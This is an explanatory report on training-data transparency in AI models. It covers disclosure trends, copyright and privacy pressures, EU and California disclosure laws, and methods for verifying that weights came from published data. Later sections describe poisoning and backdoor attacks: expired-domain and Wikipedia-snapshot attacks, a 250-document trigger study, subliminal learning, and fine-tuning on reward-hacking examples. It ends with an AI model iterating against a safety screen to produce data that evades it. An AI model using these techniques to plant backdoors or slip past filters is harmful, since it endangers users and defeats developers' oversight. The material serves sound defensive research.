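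Newer models often came with less information than older ones. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases within the same family. Disclosure scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points for its first three releases to 3 for V4-Flash. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's training data and the share of each, but later Llama reports gave only broad descriptions or categories.

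A score can also stay the same when a developer stops disclosing some information. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both met 17 criteria, but OLMo 3 met three that OLMo 2 had not and missed three that OLMo 2 had met, including disclosure of the amount of computing used in the final training run.

These trends are somewhat uncertain. The auditors credited an older document to a newer model only if the developer said it still applied, so developers whose practices had not changed lost points if they did not say so. Older models have also had more time to accumulate documentation. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, and the second human checker worked from the first one's records, so the two human checks were not independent.

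### Why developers withhold data

Of the reasons developers withhold training data, copyright has the clearest financial cost. In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued the company over books it had downloaded from pirate sites, and it settled for $1.5 billion in 2025. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic's legal exposure therefore depended on where the books had come from, which a list of training sources would reveal.

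Zingg and colleagues point out that publishing a corpus makes a lawsuit easier to bring. Anyone can search it for a novel or a photograph, using the same tools as an auditor. If the corpus is closed, a copyright owner must first find evidence that the developer used the work. Developers who publish can try to remove protected works or train the model not to repeat them, but both methods are imperfect, and nobody knows whether a court would consider them sufficient. A government or company that relies on an open-data model could also lose access to it after a lawsuit. Zingg and colleagues say that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data.

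Privacy creates a similar problem. Web crawls contain names, addresses and medical details that people posted about themselves or others, and some developers also train on conversations with their users. A company that holds such data privately can at least delete it on request, although Wan and colleagues found that Google, Meta, Amazon and others did not say in their privacy policies whether deletion requests covered training data. After publication, the developer can correct its own copy but not the copies that others have made, as happened with LAION-5B. Privacy is a good reason to withhold some data, but it does not explain why a company would refuse to say how large its corpus is or which languages it contains.

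Developers also treat data as a trade secret. They rarely disclose what it costs, but IBM has indicated that it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million on data processing and $2 million on the final pretraining run. A competitor who could download the finished corpus would save the $4 million. Publishers and others who license their data to a developer are also unlikely to let the developer give it away.

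Finally, website owners are withdrawing permission for AI developers to use their text. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, estimated in 2024 that within about a year, owners had barred AI crawlers from at least 28 percent of the text from the most actively maintained sources in C4. A developer with an older crawl may hold a lot of text whose owners now object to its use, which gives it another reason not to publish its training data if it wants to keep that text.

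All developers face these pressures, but they respond very differently. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that much depends on how highly a company values transparency. Customers also seem to matter, since the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many of these points as the others. A business that builds a model into its product takes on some of the model's legal risk, so it wants to know about the data. IBM's advertising contrasts its models with those trained on pirated material. One company declined to take part in the index because it thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for firms that sell to businesses, although the top three scorers all sell to businesses.

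### Openly licensed corpora

A developer can avoid much of the copyright problem by using only text in the public domain or licensed for reuse. The two best-known attempts to collect such text are the Common Pile and Common Corpus.

In June 2025, EleutherAI and its university partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books and government documents. To test it, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The Comma models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, trained with similar amounts of computing. They were relatively strong on knowledge and code and weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because the corpus has little text from the blogs and forums where people write about ordinary life.

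The French company Pleias coordinated Common Corpus, a dataset of about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. The models Pleias trained on it have up to 3 billion parameters, which is too small to show how a large model trained on the same data would perform.

Comma is good evidence that a developer can build a useful model without unlicensed text. But Llama 1 and 2, which it is compared with, date from 2023. Suitable text is also limited, and Apertus and Marin's largest model each need several times what either corpus offers. A developer could make up the difference by repeating the licensed text or adding machine-written text.

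A licence label can also be wrong, since people upload other people's work under free licences, and an open licence does not protect the privacy of anyone mentioned in the text. Openly licensed corpora still weaken the argument that copyright leaves developers no choice but secrecy. They give developers of modest-sized models an alternative, but nobody has yet shown that they do so for the most capable models.

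### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum, which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. The main requirements are:

- Size: one of three ranges. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
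- Public datasets: the name of each large one, with a link. "Large" means more than 3 percent of all the public data of that type used.
- Licensed data: whether the developer has bought any from rightsholders, and whether it is text, images, audio or video.
- Crawled data: the crawlers used, the period, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
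- User data: whether the developer trained on it, and which services it came from.
- Synthetic data: the models that generated it.
- Processing: how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, in general terms.

The list of public datasets could be valuable because, after a discovery like the one in LAION-5B, anyone could look up which models had used the dataset. Large publishers will be able to use the domain list to find out whether a developer crawled their sites, but the owner of a small blog may have to ask the developer, who need not answer.

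Developers do not have to disclose individual works or the proportions in which they mixed their sources. The upper end of the middle size range for text is 10,000 times the lower end. Developers also do not have to explain how they selected data to improve the model. A word filter like the one that removed so much African American English from C4 would probably not appear in the summary, because it did not target illegal content. The European Commission says it left out such details to protect trade secrets. The summary could show that a developer crawled a certain website, but not whether somebody had planted a poisoned page on it.

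The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, they must publish the weights, information about the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They do not have to publish any training data, so an open-weight model with a secret corpus gets the same exemption as a fully open one. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk do not qualify, and exempt developers must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy.

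Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now inspect models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to recover.

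California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and has no exemption for open-source models. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering the data's sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, how the developer cleaned it, and when it was collected. Unlike the EU, California requires developers to describe data cleaning in general, but it provides no template and does not require a list of domains. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it days before it took effect, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

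Neither law gives the public a way to check a summary against the training data. In the EU, the AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the data included particular works.

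## Whether anyone can verify that a model came from its published data

A fully open developer publishes its corpus, but a user who downloads the corpus and the weights has only the developer's word that the weights came from that corpus. The developer could have trained on documents it left out of the release. Users of open-source software have a way to rule out this kind of mismatch.

### Rebuilding a program and retraining a model

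Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary, the file that computers run. An attacker who breaks into the machine that does the compiling can add malicious code to the binary without changing the published source. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) explains that the free operating system projects Debian, Tails and NixOS guard against this with reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets exactly the same binary. A user can then check the official binary by compiling the source and comparing the hash of the result (a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit changes) with the official binary's hash.

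Training a model again from the same data and code does not normally give the same weights. Developers can control the random choices, such as the starting weights, by fixing the "seed" from which the software derives them. Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. A common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, which is one too few for 16,777,217, so the computer rounds that number to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice then gives two different answers:

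(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

A graphics processor splits each long sum among thousands of parallel units, and a cluster splits it again among processors. Changing the hardware, or just the number of chips, therefore changes the order of addition. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter model across four processors instead of two, and some of its next-token predictions changed before any training. Predictions changed 18 times as often in a 4-bit number format as in the usual 16-bit one. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences build up.

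Some large developers have eliminated this variation on their own machines. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software for training and running the model that repeats its results bit for bit with little loss of speed. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes repeatable training steps in a system that ran on tens of thousands of chips. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is becoming standard in industry, although it can cut the throughput of attention, one of a model's main operations, by up to 37.9 percent. Zingg and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they describe frontier training as non-deterministic.

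Outsiders gain little from this, however. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result again on the same machine, from reproducibility on different hardware. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode in PyTorch, the most widely used training software, guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. DeepSeek's engineers can repeat a training step to find a bug, but an outsider would need the same machines, software and data to do so, and DeepSeek does not publish the data.

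### The cost of retraining

Even an outsider with the right hardware would have to pay for the whole training run again. A standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many operations again. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the size of the largest model in the first Apertus release, this gives:

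6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An NVIDIA H100 processor running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of its peak, would need 4.4 million hours to repeat the pretraining. Ten thousand of them would finish in 18 days. At $2 per processor-hour, the rental would cost almost $9 million, before any post-training. The result might also be inconclusive, since an auditor who ended up with different weights could not tell whether rounding or undisclosed documents had caused the difference.

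### Why users still have to trust the developer

Zingg and colleagues say that users of a fully open model must still trust its developer, partly because retraining is expensive and uncertain. Their other reason, which would hold even if retraining were free, is that a developer could hide a backdoor in a few of the published documents. The corpus is too large to inspect closely, and nobody can work out what a model does from its weights the way a competent reader can work out what a well-written program does from its source code. If someone found the documents, the developer could claim that a stranger had posted them where crawlers would pick them up.

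Official audits have the same weakness. A government auditor might approve a corpus and training code that the developer never used, and the public would take the approval as a guarantee of the model.

Zingg and colleagues argue that whether the risk of exposure keeps developers honest depends on how large that risk is. A software company can expect somebody to notice if its binary does not match its source code, but nobody is currently likely to notice a mismatch between a model and its published data. Zingg and colleagues do not treat software as perfectly safe either, since its users still rely on build tools, other people's components and somebody having read the code.

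Better verification could show which data a developer used, but it would not make that data easier to inspect. A model could pass a perfect check even if its published corpus contained hidden harmful documents. The check would still be useful, because a developer who trained on such documents would have to publish them, and others might then find them.

### Spot checks on a training run

Researchers have proposed several cheaper alternatives to full retraining. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on records that the developer keeps during training:

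1. The developer saves checkpoints at intervals and records which data it used between them.
2. A verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and trains on the listed data.
3. The verifier compares the result with the next saved checkpoint and accepts it if the two are close enough, allowing for rounding.

The savings come from sampling, since checking every interval would just repeat the training run, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes.

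A dishonest developer can forge the training records. It might present starting weights as random when they are already close to the finished model's, or construct batches of data that push the weights in the direction it wants. It might also join the beginning of an honest run to the end of a secret one. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how a successful forgery gives a model two valid histories, one in which it trained on a particular document and one in which it did not.

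Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made forgery harder by tying the starting weights and the data order to the data itself. The developer computes a hash H of each document d, and then a hash of all those hashes together with a random number r:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, which changes the order of the whole corpus. The developer therefore cannot tailor a document to a particular point in training, because it does not know when the model will train on that document.

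They also devised a cheap test of whether a model trained on the listed data at the listed time. Models predict a passage unusually well just after training on it, and then gradually lose this advantage. The verifier measures it at several checkpoints:

memorisation = average loss on unseen documents − loss on this document

The value should be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document. If the verifier samples 1 percent of the data, the checks require about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. Choi and colleagues tested the checks on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The checks caught simulated developers who joined two training runs, invented checkpoints or skipped some of the listed data.

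The memorisation test cannot reveal documents missing from the list, because the verifier does not know what to test for, but retraining an interval can. When the researchers secretly added 5 percent of program code to one interval, retraining it gave noticeably different weights. But they acknowledge that a modest addition to a few intervals would go undetected, and that the method cannot yet detect backdoors. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, because the training examples do not exist in advance.

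Zingg and colleagues suggest a further public commitment. The developer would publish a hash of its dataset on a timestamped ledger, then wait for the next number from a randomness beacon, a service that regularly issues unpredictable random numbers. That number would determine which documents the developer uses and in what order. If it selected a tenth of the dataset, a developer who wanted 100 planted documents in the training run would have to put about 1,000 in the dataset, where reviewers would have a better chance of finding some. This would cost very little, but it is untested, and by itself it would not prove that the developer trained on the selected documents.

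### Repeating the run exactly

Proof-of-learning has to allow small differences between the original training run and the verifier's repeat of it, but only because of rounding. If the verifier could reproduce every bit, even one undisclosed document would normally cause a detectable mismatch. Researchers call this bit-for-bit approach verifiable training.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the developer calculates with more digits than necessary and then rounds the results. If one processor gets 0.73412 and another 0.73414, both round to 0.734. Values close to a boundary, such as 0.73449 and 0.73451, would still round differently, so the developer tells the auditor which way it rounded them. With this method, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical copies of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters.

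The largest verifiable training run so far appears to be that of Open-1B, a model from the company Gensyn. It has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens over 27.8 days, using 48 H100 processors. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and of the training data. They published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 training steps, and a hash for every step. A volunteer can audit a step on an ordinary PC or Mac. The computer redoes each of the 48 processors' share of the work in turn, adds the results in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights, and compares their hash with the published one.

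For most of the run, a step took the cluster 28 seconds, so replaying one on a single H100 would take about 20 minutes. The run had 80,957 steps, and Gensyn plans for many people to check a few each. How well this works depends on how many steps a developer has falsified. If 1 percent were false, an auditor who replayed 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one were false, replaying 1,000 would have a 1.2 percent chance of finding it, so volunteers would have to cover nearly the whole run to find it reliably.

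Training was five to seven times slower than with standard software. A fivefold slowdown would increase the computing time for the 70-billion-parameter example from 4.4 million processor-hours to about 22 million. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used a tenth as much data as Ai2 did for OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. The library that makes the results reproducible is also proprietary, so auditors who use Gensyn's tools depend on software from the company they are checking.

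The slowdown may shrink with CertiSum, a system from Rhyner and colleagues that does not fix the order of the sums. Order only matters when some intermediate result needs more digits than the format has, as 16,777,217 does. With little computation, CertiSum identifies most of the sums where this cannot happen, and it calculates the others exactly. In a 200-step test with an 8-billion-parameter model, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical results. At the larger input sizes, training steps on the AMD chips took 12 to 61 percent longer with CertiSum than without it. The test was very short compared with a real training run, but overheads like these would make verifiable training much more affordable for developers. A verifier would still have to repeat the calculations.

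### Proofs that nobody has to repeat

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, which anyone can check quickly without repeating the computation or seeing its inputs. In principle, even a closed developer could use one to prove that a particular dataset produced its model, while keeping both secret. Kaizen, a system described in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), proves each training step separately and combines the proofs into a single short one.

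The difficulty is how much computation the developer must do to prove that a model came from its published data. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs in under a second per training step, but for a network with only 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, another proof system, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. Proving all 80,957 training steps of Open-1B would take more than two years, even if each step took no longer to prove than one for VGG-11.

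Fine-tuning is easier to verify if the developer trains only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step for this method, and a laptop can do the final check in less than a fifth of a second.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques. Their system instead proves that a fixed set of weights achieves a stated result on test data that an auditor chooses afterwards, which is easier. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes about two minutes. The proof does not show which data the developer used, even though the "PoT" in the system's name stands for "proof of training".

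### Training inside secure hardware

Attested training relies on chips with a trusted execution environment, an area that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. When training starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. The code then records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces in a signed report. Users check the signatures and compare the hashes with those of the published files. Zingg and colleagues see this check as a real advantage of fully open models, because the public cannot compare the hashes without the files. Users would still have to trust the chip maker and trust that nobody can break into the protected area.

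Most secure hardware has been built into general-purpose processors, which are too slow for training large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which an ordinary graphics processor does the heavy calculations and the secure processor checks random samples of them.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains that NVIDIA now builds secure environments into its graphics processors too. Training a large model takes many processors, so the protection also has to cover the data they exchange. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the hardware in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips encrypts the fast links between processors. Zingg and colleagues know of attested training only for small models and fine-tuning, but think the hardware limits may soon disappear.

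### Training data from closed models

Even proof that a model came from its published corpus would not fully account for the model's origins if a less open model had written part of that corpus. Much of the mathematics and coding data for NVIDIA's Nemotron models consists of answers written by language models. The Apertus team used model-written answers in post-training and used another model to help score them against the project's charter.

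Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text in which a reader can't see it, an effect they call subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often gave the teacher's. An auditor reading the student's fine-tuning data would have found only lists of numbers.

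Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, fine-tuning raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 percent, but only to 12.9 percent when the researchers tested the student model without the system prompt used in training.

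Cloud and colleagues also found that traits generally did not pass between models built on different base models. An open model trained from scratch on a closed model's text is therefore unlikely to pick up hidden preferences from lists of numbers. It can still learn biases that are more open in the text, such as a consistent slant in answers about politics, which reviewers may miss in millions of documents. The experiments do show that inspecting every training example is not always enough to predict what a model will learn.

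### What users of an open model can check

Anyone who downloads open weights can compute their hash and confirm they have the same model that researchers examined. Users of a closed service can only test its behaviour, and the company may replace the model or serve a cheaper one without telling them. Users of open weights can also repeat the developer's benchmarks on the exact model they plan to use. If the training data is open too, they can search it for the benchmark questions.

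Open weights also let auditors check whether a company that hosts a model for others is running the one it advertises. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that, apart from some compressed models, outputs were identical down to the last bit when the hardware, software and settings stayed the same. An auditor who knows those conditions can recompute a sample of the company's answers and see whether they match.

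With checkpoints, data and code, outsiders can also test part of the developer's account of training. Choi and colleagues could run their memorisation test on Pythia without special access because EleutherAI had published the checkpoints and the exact order of the data. The results fitted that order, which is good evidence that Pythia trained on the listed documents when EleutherAI said it did, but does not rule out other data. Researchers can also retrain a short stretch from a checkpoint, which should expose large undisclosed additions to the data in that stretch.

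Such checks make some lies about training data risky. A developer who secretly trained on a large collection of pirated books would have to produce false checkpoints and data records that could pass tests run by anyone, at any time after release. The checks are much less likely to catch a developer who added a few documents to create a backdoor. Hatta proposes that independent organisations retrain small open models in full and sample parts of the training of larger ones, then publish the hashes, as volunteers already do for software.

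Most of these checks do not require a developer to publish its data. Choi and colleagues designed theirs for an auditor with confidential access to a developer's data, code and checkpoints, which a closed developer could grant. The public would then have to trust the auditor.

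## How training data is poisoned, and whether open or curated data helps

A developer can publish its training data honestly and still have trained on text that an attacker planted there. Attackers usually poison data this way to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input.

Backdoors exploit the ordinary way models learn to predict the next token. If nonsense always follows a rare phrase in the training data, the model makes fewer errors by predicting nonsense after that phrase, and hardly any other documents train it to do otherwise. The rest of the corpus teaches the model to write normally everywhere else, so its benchmark scores barely change and a tester who does not know the trigger sees nothing unusual.

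### How planted text reaches a corpus

Anyone can post text online and hope that a crawler collects it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for attackers to rely less on luck.

One way to poison datasets that, like LAION-5B, are lists of links to images is to buy expired domain names that the links point to. People who download the dataset afterwards get the attacker's images with the old captions. For at most $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, an attacker could have bought the domains for 0.1 percent of its images for $1,000.

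The team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them and counted the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60 percent of the time. In a similar test, Stable Diffusion's safety filter wrongly flagged a chosen picture more than 90 percent of the time.

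The other attack targets Wikipedia. Many developers train on official copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if a bad edit is made just before an article is copied, it stays in that copy even after editors revert it on the site. Using only records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5 percent of the English articles in a copy, though they expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that.

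Researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack on links. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain had both changed hands and changed its pictures, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing an advertisement. A partial check of LAION-400M also turned up nothing malicious.

Some of these weaknesses now have a remedy. Six of the datasets publish a hash of every image, and the most popular download tool can reject images that don't match their hashes, but only if the user turns that option on. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. They estimated that waiting a day would catch 90 percent of bad edits, while waiting five minutes would catch 50 percent.

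### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a certain percentage of the training corpus, as researchers used to assume. If they did, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1 percent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, more than most attackers could plant. The study was the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning at the time, and its team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

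The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models learned from 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The rest, all small, learned from half or twice as many. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

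The researchers tested for the backdoor by giving each model 300 unfamiliar passages, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how improbable text is, so gibberish scores high, and an increase of 50 already means visibly worse writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes, but with 100 the attack failed. The poisoned models wrote normally without the trigger.

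The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

That is one token in about 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest models normally trained on, a share more than twenty times as large, but the backdoor worked no better. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text around them. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would make up for the dilution.

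Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They resumed training a Pythia model from its halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They could do this because EleutherAI had published the checkpoints, data and code. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. They found the same result when they fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service.

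The pretraining backdoors only made models produce gibberish or German. They did not make a model leak data, write insecure code or drop its refusals. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, and describes earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

It is also uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough to poison today's largest models. The models in the experiment were trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model was trained on more than 200. The results are still good evidence that protection against poisoning does not grow in proportion to the size of the corpus.

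According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, getting poisoned documents into the corpus is harder for attackers than writing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This is why the weakness in Wikipedia's copies matters. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, the corpus of the first OLMo models. That is roughly 1,700 times the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment.

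### When clean data strengthens the poison

In those experiments, clean data made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data.

The researchers began with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues had found with lists of numbers. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

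Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The name and the number task always occur together, so the model links German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task has nothing to do with German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

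L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76 percent. With unrelated clean data, q is 0 and L stays at 3 percent. The formula matches the general pattern but does not explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without any clean data.

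The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the test it was being graded on, each with a system prompt that asked for this. When they then asked the model unrelated questions under the same prompt, another model judged 6.7 percent of the answers misaligned, up from 4.3 percent before fine-tuning. The figure rose to 15.7 percent when four-fifths of the training examples were instead normal answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. Under the normal prompt it stayed at 4.5 percent, so a tester who used only that prompt would have missed the change.

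The models were small, and almost all the language-model experiments used LoRA instead of fine-tuning all the weights. When the team fine-tuned all the weights of another model on the number lists, the model learned the German backdoor but usually lost it later in training. The team did not test pretraining. Still, the results show a weakness in a common form of curation. A developer that tests a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing that dataset with its own clean data. A reviewer would need to see the whole mixture, including the post-training data.

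### Reading and searching a public corpus

Public inspection is unlikely to uncover a small attack before training. OLMo 2 32B was trained on 3.2 billion documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, a team that read 100,000 documents at random would have less than a 1 percent chance of seeing one. A search tool such as infini-gram could find all 250 quickly, but only if the person searching already knew the trigger.

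Automatic checks make crude poisoning less likely to succeed. A filter for improbable text would probably have removed the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment, since they were full of random tokens. It would be less likely to remove documents that switched from fluent English to fluent German. Deduplication would probably not have helped, because the poisoned texts had little in common except the trigger.

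Poisoned data can also be harder to recognise than either of these. Zingg and colleagues cite experiments in which a poisoned model learned to produce text that never appeared in its training data. They also cite a method for encrypting a harmful capability so that only the trigger unlocks it. Even a reviewer who read every document might miss such attacks.

A public corpus is more useful once someone notices a model behaving strangely. Anyone who discovers a trigger can search for it, find the documents and the sites they came from, and check whether other public corpora contain them. With a closed corpus, only the developer can do this. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must choose their documents before defenders start looking. Publication extends that advantage because anyone can apply a better detection tool to the same files years later, although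 people may have been using the model all that time.

### Vetted sources, fixed copies and provenance records

A developer can lower the risk by taking text only from places where strangers cannot easily write. Planting text in a public forum is much easier than planting it in a scanned nineteenth-century novel. Even Wikipedia, which people trust because its editors correct bad edits, can be a source of poisoned text if a developer copies a page before the correction is made. Vetting websites also does not protect against people with legitimate access. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

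Publishing hashes for a fixed copy of a dataset lets users check that their files match the maintainer's, which stops an attacker from replacing images after release. Checking hashes doesn't detect poison that was already in the maintainer's copy, such as a vandalised article in a copy of Wikipedia.

Hash checks also reject many harmless images when a dataset is distributed as links. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Most of the mismatches had innocent causes, such as resizing or compression. A strict check would therefore have discarded more than 60 percent of the images still online. More tolerant fingerprints accept resized images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes. Developers can avoid this problem by distributing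 the images instead of links, if they have the legal right to do so.

Provenance records show where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. They make it much easier to clean up after an attack, although they cannot show that a document is harmless. If a site turns out to be compromised, the developer can delete everything collected from it after the break-in. Carlini and colleagues relied on such information when they searched for real attacks by comparing the dates when domains changed hands with the dates when the datasets were released. Many developers could not supply it, however. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that even some models advertised as fully transparent have poor records of where their data came from.

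### What a published filter tells an attacker

Filters are the main automatic defence, and they work best against data that resembles the poison their designers expected. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model practised against a safety screen until it produced training data that passed the screen and still made a small research model misaligned.

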